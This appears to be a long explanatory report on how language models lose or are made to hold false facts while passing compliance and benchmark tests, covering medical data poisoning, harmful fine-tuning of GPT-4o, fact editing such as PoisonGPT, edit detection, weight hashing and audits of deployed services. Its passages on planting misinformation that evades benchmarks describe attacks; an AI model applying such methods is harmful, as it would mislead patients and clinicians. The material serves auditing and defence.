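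The team then tried smaller amounts of misinformation. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 false articles, led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same 0.001% level.

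The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 5% of answers were harmful before, a relative increase would bring the share to 5.2%, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 9.8%. Carew, a physician who summarized the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the misinformation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is only moderate evidence that the smallest amount of misinformation causes harm. Carew also notes that the team used a single training dataset.

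The benchmarks may have missed the damage because of their format. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual medical benchmarks as closed-ended, exam-style questions. As with the pruned models, a model can score well on such questions even if its open-ended answers have become worse. The exams may also have contained few questions on the targeted topics. Further training on instructions did not repair the models, so an assistant built from one would probably have kept the misinformation.

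Alber and colleagues' remedy is a program that picks out the medical terms in each answer and compares the claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the program caught 91.9% of malicious content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flagged content that was harmful. These figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. That proportion would be higher in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the simulation.

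### Bad advice from fine-tuning

An attacker can also corrupt a finished model by fine-tuning it. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained some versions of GPT-4o on good advice about hospital patients and others on harmful advice. They then asked each version for advice on 200 other patients and tested it on three medical benchmarks. The table compares the two groups' results in percent.

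| Harmful training | Advice given to the 200 patients | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against COVID-19 vaccination | Vaccine recommended: 99.5 → 20.4 | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| For a dangerous drug combination | Combination recommended: 0.5 → 60.2 | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
| For unnecessary tests | MRI scan recommended: 45.5 → 97.0 | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

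Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark results as similar. Two of the nine scores, the vaccine model's on MedMCQA and the drug model's on PubMedQA, fell by more than sampling error would easily explain. But a hospital would need the matching clean model to notice either drop. The three clean models scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, so the drug model's 61.2% would not look suspicious by itself.

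Questions about 200 patients were enough to expose the bad vaccine advice because every question concerned vaccination. Yang and colleagues tested the models' recommendations but not their open recall of facts about vaccines or drugs, so the models may still have held the correct facts.

### Altering a single fact

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin (2023), was an early demonstration of a much narrower change. They edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, to output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, changed by only 0.1%, but that benchmark was unlikely to detect a false answer about the moon. Their company, Mithril Security, had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a tool to prove where models came from.

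Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of edit on 1,025 biomedical facts in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. One edit makes a model say that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it treats high blood sugar. The edits changed about 1.1% of a model's weights and left its perplexity the same. They made the false answers much more probable, even when the researchers reworded the questions.

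Exam questions about an altered fact can reveal the edit. Han and colleagues also wrote false statements tailored to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to edit a Llama 3 model. The edited model answered those questions differently from the original model 36% of the time, so the edit went undetected in the other 64% of cases.

### Why random questions miss a planted fact

Suppose a tester draws 2,000 different questions at random from a pool covering a million facts. If an attacker has altered one of those facts, the chance that the test includes it is

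2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.2%

An even chance of including it would take 500,000 questions. If the attacker has altered K facts, the chance of including at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − 0.002)ᴷ

The table compares a single altered fact with wider damage.

| Facts changed, out of a million | Expected number in the test | Chance that the test includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
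| 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

Including an altered fact doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. An assistant that normally gets 60% of the questions right makes 800 errors in this test, and two more would not stand out. A hundred more would lower its score from 60% to 55%, which a test of this size can detect. (A later section explains how to choose the number of questions.)

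Random questions are therefore suited to detecting diffuse loss, in which a model loses many facts across many subjects, as it can after pruning or quantisation. Detecting a targeted change requires questions about the facts that matter. A hospital could list the facts its staff rely on about maximum doses and dangerous drug combinations, then ask the model about every one. This would miss false facts outside the list, but an attacker who wants to harm patients would probably choose something that doctors or patients ask about.

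The models in Alber and colleagues' study fall between these extremes, because the misinformation affected whole medical topics and spread to others. A random sample of open medical questions would be much more likely to reveal that damage than to reveal one altered dose.

Rewording each question can help, but it is not a reliable check. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword their questions, the success rate of harmful fine-tuning fell by about 43 percentage points on average for GPT-4o, but by only 17 points for a Llama 3.3 model. The reduction mostly disappeared in both models when the harmful training had included reworded questions. Han and colleagues' false facts also survived rewording. A model that gives the same false answer every time will pass a consistency test, so the tester needs to know the correct answer.

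### The original fact may still be there

An edited model often still stores the original fact, even though it no longer outputs it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied edits made to GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with two common methods, ROME and MEMIT. They trained a mask, which sets certain weights in an edited layer to zero, to undo many different edits at once. They then applied it to edits it had not been trained on.

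The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. The models then ranked the original answer above the planted one in 68–82% of the new cases. By a stricter measure, their top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60–78% of cases. The mask could not have learned the answers to these new questions, so the original facts must have survived elsewhere in the model. In the terms used for other kinds of damage, the edits caused access failures rather than erasure.

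Holmov and colleagues explain that an edit adds an unusually strong signal, which draws the attention of later layers away from the original fact. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which supports this explanation. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that edited models remained prone to giving the original answer, even when they scored almost perfectly on standard tests of editing. A tester who asks about the same fact in several contexts might therefore see both answers.

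Editing sometimes causes obvious damage too. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and a few raised it above a million. But they raised Llama 3.2's perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.59, so normal perplexity doesn't show that a model is unedited.

### Detecting edits from a model's confidence

Editing a fact leaves a strong signal that can reveal the change. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell edited facts from unedited ones, using the model's last-layer activity and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens for each question. The classifier needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited.

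The team tested the classifier on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four editing methods and two sets of facts. Its F1 score ranged from 53.6% to 98.0%, compared with just under 50% on unedited models, where it could only guess. It scored at least 74% on edits made with ROME and MEMIT, but did worse on the other two methods, which change a model's confidence less selectively. A classifier trained on the original versions of the models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions, so a tester would not need to know any of the edited facts in advance.

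In its best result, the classifier had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%, which is still not accurate enough to single out one altered fact among a million. If half the test facts were edited, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, checking a million facts would produce about 14,000 false alarms and at most one real detection. Checking 1,000 important facts would produce about 14 false alarms, few enough for a person to check.

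The method may also work less well on newer models. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME raised GPT-2 XL's average probability for its answer from 0.045 to 0.87, a shift of almost four standard deviations. In Llama 3.2, the shift was only about a third of a standard deviation. The classifier needs access to a model's probabilities or internal activity. Youssef and colleagues also assumed that the tester knew which editing method the attacker had used. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) concludes that such requirements, along with poor results in some settings, limit the practical value of detecting edits.

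### Trusted copies and records of origin

Comparing weights avoids the sampling problem because it covers every fact at once. Han and colleagues suggest hashing the weights, which produces a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing the result with the hash of the official copy. Changing even one weight should produce a different hash. They had not tested the approach in large-scale use.

A different hash shows that the weights have changed, but not which facts changed or whether the change was malicious. Ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation also alter the hash. If testers have a clean version to compare against, the size of the changes might offer another clue. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more harmful examples tended to produce larger added weights in Llama 3.3, but they caution that a tester with no clean version couldn't tell whether a model's weights were unusually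 large.

A matching hash also can't show that the official model is sound. If its developer trained it on misinformation, as in Alber and colleagues' experiment, every exact copy will contain the same errors. Retraining the model to check its origin is seldom practical. Huynh and Hardouin note that it may cost too much, and that small random differences in hardware and software prevent an exact match even with the same data and code.

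Goh and colleagues want hospitals to require a verifiable account of a model's origin, training data and later modifications before using it. They also recommend testing models on complex cases, because they expect manipulated logic to show up in a model's reasoning. They report no experiment testing this, and Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, because the models in that study learned to justify bad advice with plausible medical reasons. A complex case that doesn't involve the altered fact would miss it, just as a random question would.

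Hash checks and most tests for edits require access to the model's weights or internal activity. People who use an assistant through a company's website usually have no such access, so they have to judge the assistant by its answers.

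## Changes in deployed assistants

People who use an assistant online can't see when its operator changes the model or the software that runs it. Software faults lowered the quality of Claude's replies for several weeks in 2025, and outside audits have found services whose replies don't match those of the model they advertise. But those audits did not measure both compliance and open recall, and no provider appears to have published repeated scores on both for the same deployed model. Nobody outside these companies can therefore say whether a deployed assistant has lost factual recall while still passing compliance tests.

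### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users began to report worse replies from Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, attributes the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | What happened | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for very long prompts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
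| Corrupted output | Very unlikely tokens sometimes received a high probability | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Token selection | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not given |

The routing fault got worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than average.

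Corrupted output was easier to notice. A user who wrote in English might get a reply with a Thai greeting in the middle, or code with obvious errors. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Willison quotes a company notice that gives the duration of the problem in Opus 4.1 as 56.5 hours.

The token-selection fault could most directly have produced wrong facts. The model computed its probabilities at 16 bits, but other software converted some steps to 32 bits. The two could therefore disagree about which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed an error in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for some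 workloads.

Suppose a model gives 1926 by far the highest probability as the queen's birth year. If the software drops that answer, the assistant may reply 1931 even though its weights still make 1926 the most likely answer. This would be an access failure, and repairing the software would end it. Anthropic published no recall, instruction-following or refusal scores from the period, so nobody can tell how often this happened or whether compliance also declined.

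### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of users. It says these evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

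An average score can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose an assistant normally answers 60% of 1,000 fact-recall questions correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the fault affects about eight questions, five of which the assistant would have got right. Failing all five would lower its score only from 60% to 59.5%. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the fault would affect about 96 questions that the assistant normally gets right. Its score would drop by almost ten points if it failed all of them, but by only about one point if it failed a tenth.

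Complaints can reveal damage that doesn't show up in an average score, because they come from the people most affected. But they are poor evidence on their own. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and Willison notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It did not say whether these include open recall.

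### Complaints about coding assistants

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one. Codex performed slightly worse on some older hardware and in conversations that the software had repeatedly shortened into summaries. A fault in token selection also made replies switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

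The team also noticed that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools and recommended simpler setups for the best performance. Complaints can increase when users' habits change, even if the model stays the same. As with Claude, the account includes no scores for factual recall, refusal or instruction-following.

Claude Code had a new round of problems in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces them to three product changes:

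- **Less reasoning.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March to 10 April, a fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from conversations that had been idle for over an hour. Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
- **Shorter replies.** On 16 April the company added a system-prompt instruction to keep final replies under about 100 words unless a task needed more. It removed the instruction four days later.

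None of these changes altered the model's weights. Deleting the reasoning made Claude lose track of its current task, which is different from failing to recall a fact learned in training. Less reasoning could affect recall, since Calderon and colleagues found that models produce some facts only after extra reasoning, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. In a broader set of evaluations run later, two models' scores fell by 3% on one evaluation. An instruction-following test might have missed this damage, because a model that wrote shorter replies was following the prompt. Anthropic describes the harm as a loss of coding quality and gives no figures for factual accuracy.

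The changes also didn't affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Someone testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

Such notices still appear, often with little detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported a possible problem on 27 October that affected three parts of the company's API. The opening notice did not give a cause or measure the damage.

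### Differences between versions of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of a deployed assistant, tested compliance and knowledge in the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tests included sensitive questions, US medical licensing questions and questions that required combining several facts.

GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. GPT-4 also became worse at following users' instructions, which the researchers considered a common factor behind many of the changes. A compliance test could have detected that decline, so GPT-4's overall pattern was not one of losing accuracy while still passing such tests.

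A lower score in such a comparison may reflect a change in the form of the replies instead of a loss of ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou themselves attribute part of the drop in GPT-4's score on prime numbers to the model being less likely to work step by step when prompted to. Similarly, if a new version adds formatting marks around a correct program and a coding test tries to run the whole reply, the reply will fail even though the model can still write the program.

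The study also compared versions with different names, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out. The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI changed a model without changing its version name. Two other projects tested services more often. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 language benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

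Outside testers now routinely measure factual accuracy when a company releases a new version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model scored eight points higher for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and that the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. So a replacement can improve recall as well as reduce it. But a test at launch can't show whether that version gets worse later.

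### Comparing a service with the published model

Auditors can download an open model such as Llama and compare this fixed copy with a company's service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent the same prompts many times to the service and to their own copy, then tested whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same model.

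The test first compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and finds the share of positions at which both have the same character. Let a be the average share for two replies from the reference copy, b the average for two replies from the service, and c the average for one reply from each. The distance between the services is

distance = a + b − 2c

If the models are identical, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If a = 0.10, b = 0.12 and c = 0.09, the distance is 0.04. A program can check whether chance could explain that distance by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating it each time. If almost none of the shuffled groups are as far apart as the real ones, the models are judged to differ.

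In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models, including quantised ones. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) from nine providers in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published model.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed at least one test. They included all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon. All of the endpoints from Together passed, although that company had disclosed that it used quantisation, so a pass doesn't prove that a service runs an unaltered model. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

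A failed test doesn't show that a service has lost facts either. Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference model's, which could happen if its software favored the most probable words. One prompt was the start of a passage about a book of interviews. All three published replies from Perplexity dated the book to 1988, while the reference model gave 1981 once and 1990 once. The test detects that difference in variety but doesn't check which date is right.

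Gao and colleagues compared the distances with accuracy on a coding test and found that differences in distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. They did not test open recall or refusal. One set of prompts contained instructions, but they did not score whether the replies followed them.

### Watching for changes hour by hour

Newer methods make frequent checks much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to each endpoint every hour and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages over two successive sets of 24 requests:

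S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

where the sum covers the n tokens seen. They flagged a change if S exceeded 1.0 and was also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

The team tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked about some earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

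This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it can't distinguish that from new hardware or a rewritten system prompt. One suspected change was probably a superficial fix to how the software turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. The 37 changes are therefore a count of services that altered something, whether or not their models lost knowledge.

Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities this monitoring needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies, and reports using it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

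Other audits try to identify the model a service is running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed partly to detect quantised substitutes, which can lose facts at four-bit precision. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices can identify a model. With five such questions and 250 requests, the method detected most substitutions among 16 models, and an audit cost under five cents on the models they priced.

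On some models, a small change to the settings made the test reject an endpoint that was running the right model. Miao and colleagues also mention a rival audit, KBF, that uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. KBF is closer to a fact-recall probe, but it is meant to check a model's identity, not to measure how many facts the model has lost.

### Resellers with different medical and safety scores

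*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, comes closest to providing paired scores for deployed services. The audit found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them against the official services, using medical, legal, maths and science questions as well as harmful requests.

Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of the MedQA medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service, but what the resellers sold as the same model averaged 37%. When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing the characters, a judge model scored the official replies at 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' at about 0.67. A customer who tested only harmful requests would have thought the resold model safer and missed the drop in medical accuracy.

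Harmfulness may be lower because a less capable assistant fails to decode the reversed text, not because it refuses more often. The medical questions were multiple-choice and also required reasoning, so they don't measure open recall. Zhang and colleagues also ran no instruction-following test. The results resemble silent loss but can't establish it.

The researchers tested the three resold versions with LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that compares a service's replies to a fixed set of prompts with those of known models. It identified all three as Gemini-2.5-flash, so the resellers may not have swapped the model. Altered settings could have caused the fall in accuracy, but the audit did not determine the cause.

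Across all models, 11 of the 24 resold endpoints failed the fingerprint check. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time, so error alone is unlikely to explain so many failures. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested that Qwen model directly, it scored 42.9% on the GPQA science questions, against 44.6% for the official GPT-4o-mini, and 3.3% on competition maths, against 14.4%. A customer who relied on the science test would have had little reason to suspect a swap. The researchers did not ask open-recall questions, which might have exposed it.

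## Why compliance tests miss lost facts

Compliance tests miss lost facts because they score a reply's form or the assistant's willingness to help, not whether the reply is true. They can still reveal the damage indirectly if it also makes the assistant worse at following instructions. It is less clear why facts sometimes disappear while compliance holds. One explanation is that a model has to store each fact separately, whereas the same few habits of behavior apply to almost every prompt. Experiments support parts of this explanation, and the rest is conjecture.

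### True and false answers in the same form

Suppose an assistant answers 60% of factual questions correctly. Users ask for one sentence without capital letters, and the assistant obeys 84% of the time, whether or not its answer is true. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a reply is true once it has passed the format check:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.84 / 0.84 = 1, so the odds stay at 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 and the chance that the reply is true stays at 60%. If the assistant later loses facts and answers only 45% of the questions correctly, 840 out of 1,000 replies still pass, but the number of false answers among them rises from 336 to 462.

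The ratio for a real assistant could differ from one if hard questions led the assistant both to answer wrongly and to break the required format. Mittal found little interference between format and recall. Adding a formatting instruction to TriviaQA questions changed the share of correct answers by less than a point in all three models, although adding one to MMLU questions lowered accuracy by 6–10 points. These averages don't show whether correct answers passed the format check more often than wrong ones.

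Refusal tests are no better at detecting false answers. A correct refusal of a harmful request contains no fact to check, and XSTest passes any direct answer to a harmless question.

A test can avoid this problem by making the required form depend on the right answer. *KCIF* (Murthy, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) added simple instructions to multiple-choice knowledge questions, such as changing the case of the answer or increasing a number. Scores fell by 40–50% in large models and by more than 80% in some smaller ones. Passing such a test is evidence of knowledge, but a low combined score doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or mishandled the instruction.

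### Damage that affects both abilities

Developers usually want to know whether a change has damaged the whole assistant, not whether one reply is true. A compliance score can help if changes that remove facts also tend to weaken compliance.

Suppose a developer estimates a 30% chance that a change made an assistant lose many facts. Suppose also that an assistant with its facts intact scores in the normal range on a compliance test 95% of the time. The table uses invented figures to show how much the test result should affect the developer's estimate.

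| Link between the two kinds of damage | Chance of a normal score if facts are lost | Chance of lost facts after a normal score | Chance of lost facts after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Weak | 80% | 27% | 63% |
| Strong | 20% | 8% | 87% |

For a strong link, the calculation after a normal score is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 8%

A normal compliance score is fairly reassuring about factual recall if the two are strongly linked, but it means little if the link is weak. Even then, a low score would be a good reason to investigate.

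How closely factual recall and instruction-following decline together depends on what caused the damage. In *UniComp*, pruning and quantisation affected Llama-3.1-8B's fact recognition and instruction-following together. Pruning two of every four weights with Wanda left 7% of its MMLU margin above chance and 44% of its IFBench score, while four-bit AWQ quantisation left nearly all of both. The distilled Minitron models, by contrast, lost far more instruction-following than knowledge. A low IFBench score would therefore have been a useful sign of lost knowledge in the pruned models but a misleading one in the distilled models.

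Even in pruned models, a compliance test may be too imprecise to detect lost facts. When SparseGPT removed half of Llama's weights, the model lost 36% of its MMLU margin, but its IFBench score fell only from 28.3% to 25.0%, a drop within sampling error.

Severe damage is easier to detect. When Dhoka and colleagues removed four of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B, five of the six abilities they measured fell to chance level. But in the base models that Martra pruned, IFEval scores rose as MMLU scores fell, so a tester who relied on IFEval alone would have seen an improvement.

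Repairing a pruned model can also weaken the link between compliance scores and factual recall. Salim and colleagues suggest retraining pruned models on instruction data, which could restore compliance without restoring facts. In the invented example, the chance that a model with a normal compliance score has lost facts rises from 8% when the link is strong to 27% when it is weak.

### How much room facts need

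Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model can store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes

log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of weights. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, across many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a birth date uses the capacity of about eight weights. A model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

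Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights of fully trained models to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to four bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. This is a much larger loss than the 3–8% that Wang and colleagues found in most of their four-bit assistants. The difference may be because Allen-Zhu and Li filled their models with facts, while ordinary models have unused capacity.

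Other experiments give widely different estimates of capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data and found about 3.6 bits per weight. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. In all three experiments, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) analyses a memory of B bits shared by M independent facts, which leaves B/M bits for each. Adding facts can therefore lower accuracy on those already stored. But when several answers follow from one fact by known rules, the memory needs to hold only that fact. For example, a birth date also gives the month and the day of the week. This is conjecture, but a habit such as obeying a format instruction may be an extreme case, since one rule can apply to any number of prompts.

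Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how factual recall varies with size in ordinary models, using about 1,300 questions that ranged from common facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points.

Newer models recalled little more than older models of the same size. Their scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, which rely more on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. These results support the idea that, without more weights, better training can improve a skill but not recall of a large collection of facts.

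Li compared six reference models and dropped questions that a larger one missed and a smaller one answered correctly, which probably strengthened the link between fact-test scores and model size. However, SimpleQA scores were linked to size about as strongly in the ten models with published results. Li treats instruction-following as a skill that can improve without more weights, but did not compare the fact test with any compliance test.

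### How little information a habit needs

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to make a pre-trained model follow instructions. They looked for the shortest program that would bring the model to a given IFEval score. The program could contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights.

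Programs of roughly 10 to 25 million bits (1 to 3 megabytes) reached the best scores for models with 3 to 32 billion weights. If each birth date takes 16 bits, 25 million bits could hold about 1.6 million birth dates, while a 7-billion-weight model storing 2 bits per weight could hold nearly 900 million.

These figures are upper limits, because a shorter program might exist. They also count only the information added to a model that could already process language. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 reached 68.5% on IFEval after pre-training, but only 26.6% when the researchers started from random weights. Following instructions therefore depends on much more of the model than the added information. The 26.6% score also supports the suspicion that poor text can pass many of IFEval's checks.

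Interpretability researchers have likewise found that refusal depends on a small number of directions in a model's internal activity.

Instruction-following may be easy to break even if it takes little training to add, and it failed first in some pruned models. It might survive other kinds of damage for two reasons, both plausible but still conjecture. First, nearly every fine-tuning example gives the model practice in replying to a request, while few or none may mention the queen's birth date. Second, pruning methods such as Wanda tend to keep weights that receive strong inputs on sample text, which could protect the weights that most prompts use.

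### Facts and shared skills in the same weights

Research that Li reviewed describes the feed-forward part of each layer as a store of facts. One set of weights responds to a pattern, such as a mention of the Azores, and another makes related words more likely. Models can also store facts elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no feed-forward parts still stored close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact.

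Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate narrowly used weights from widely shared ones. They split the feed-forward weights in three layers of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 into components. Using about 20 million tokens of text, they estimated how sharply the model's prediction error would respond to a change in each component:

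curvature = λ × μ

Here μ measures the strength of a pattern in the weights' inputs, and λ measures how strongly the error responds to a pattern in their outputs. A component that matters for only a few facts has lower average curvature than one that helps with many kinds of text, because most text doesn't use the few-fact component. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components, keeping 60% of the total curvature, and retested the model.

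| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Recall of facts fell, while the ability to use supplied text remained largely intact. Recall fell most for rare facts, with accuracy on companies' chief executives dropping by 78%. This is good evidence that damage to weights can reduce recall without harming broader skills as much.

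The maths result makes it harder to separate facts from habits. In one problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized some sums or depend on narrowly used weights to calculate precisely.

The researchers also chose which layers to edit, and how heavily, based on how well the edit suppressed memorized text. The experiment therefore shows that someone can target recall, but it doesn't show that ordinary pruning or quantisation will damage recall first. None of the task groups tested compliance, so it remains conjecture that instruction-following would survive as well as logical reasoning did.

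### Losses that storage can't explain

In an access failure, the model still holds the fact, so limited capacity can't explain the failure. Worked examples recovered most of the medical model's missing answers, and Wen and colleagues found that pruned models could often choose answers they no longer produced.

These failures may leave compliance intact because a factual question has very few acceptable answers, while many responses can satisfy a format instruction. For example, pruning changed the model's answer about the Azores, but almost any answer would have satisfied an instruction to reply in one sentence. A small change in how likely the model is to give each answer could therefore lower recall long before it affected a format score. This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test.

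A change in behavior can also look like a loss of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on Li's questions and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Opus 4.8 declined to answer more often, and Li thinks this explains its lower score better than a loss of knowledge does.

### Raters misled by style

Human raters can catch false replies that pass a format check, but only if they notice the errors. Suppose 60% of answers are true, and raters approve 90% of true answers and 75% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so approval raises the chance that an answer is true only from 60% to 64%.

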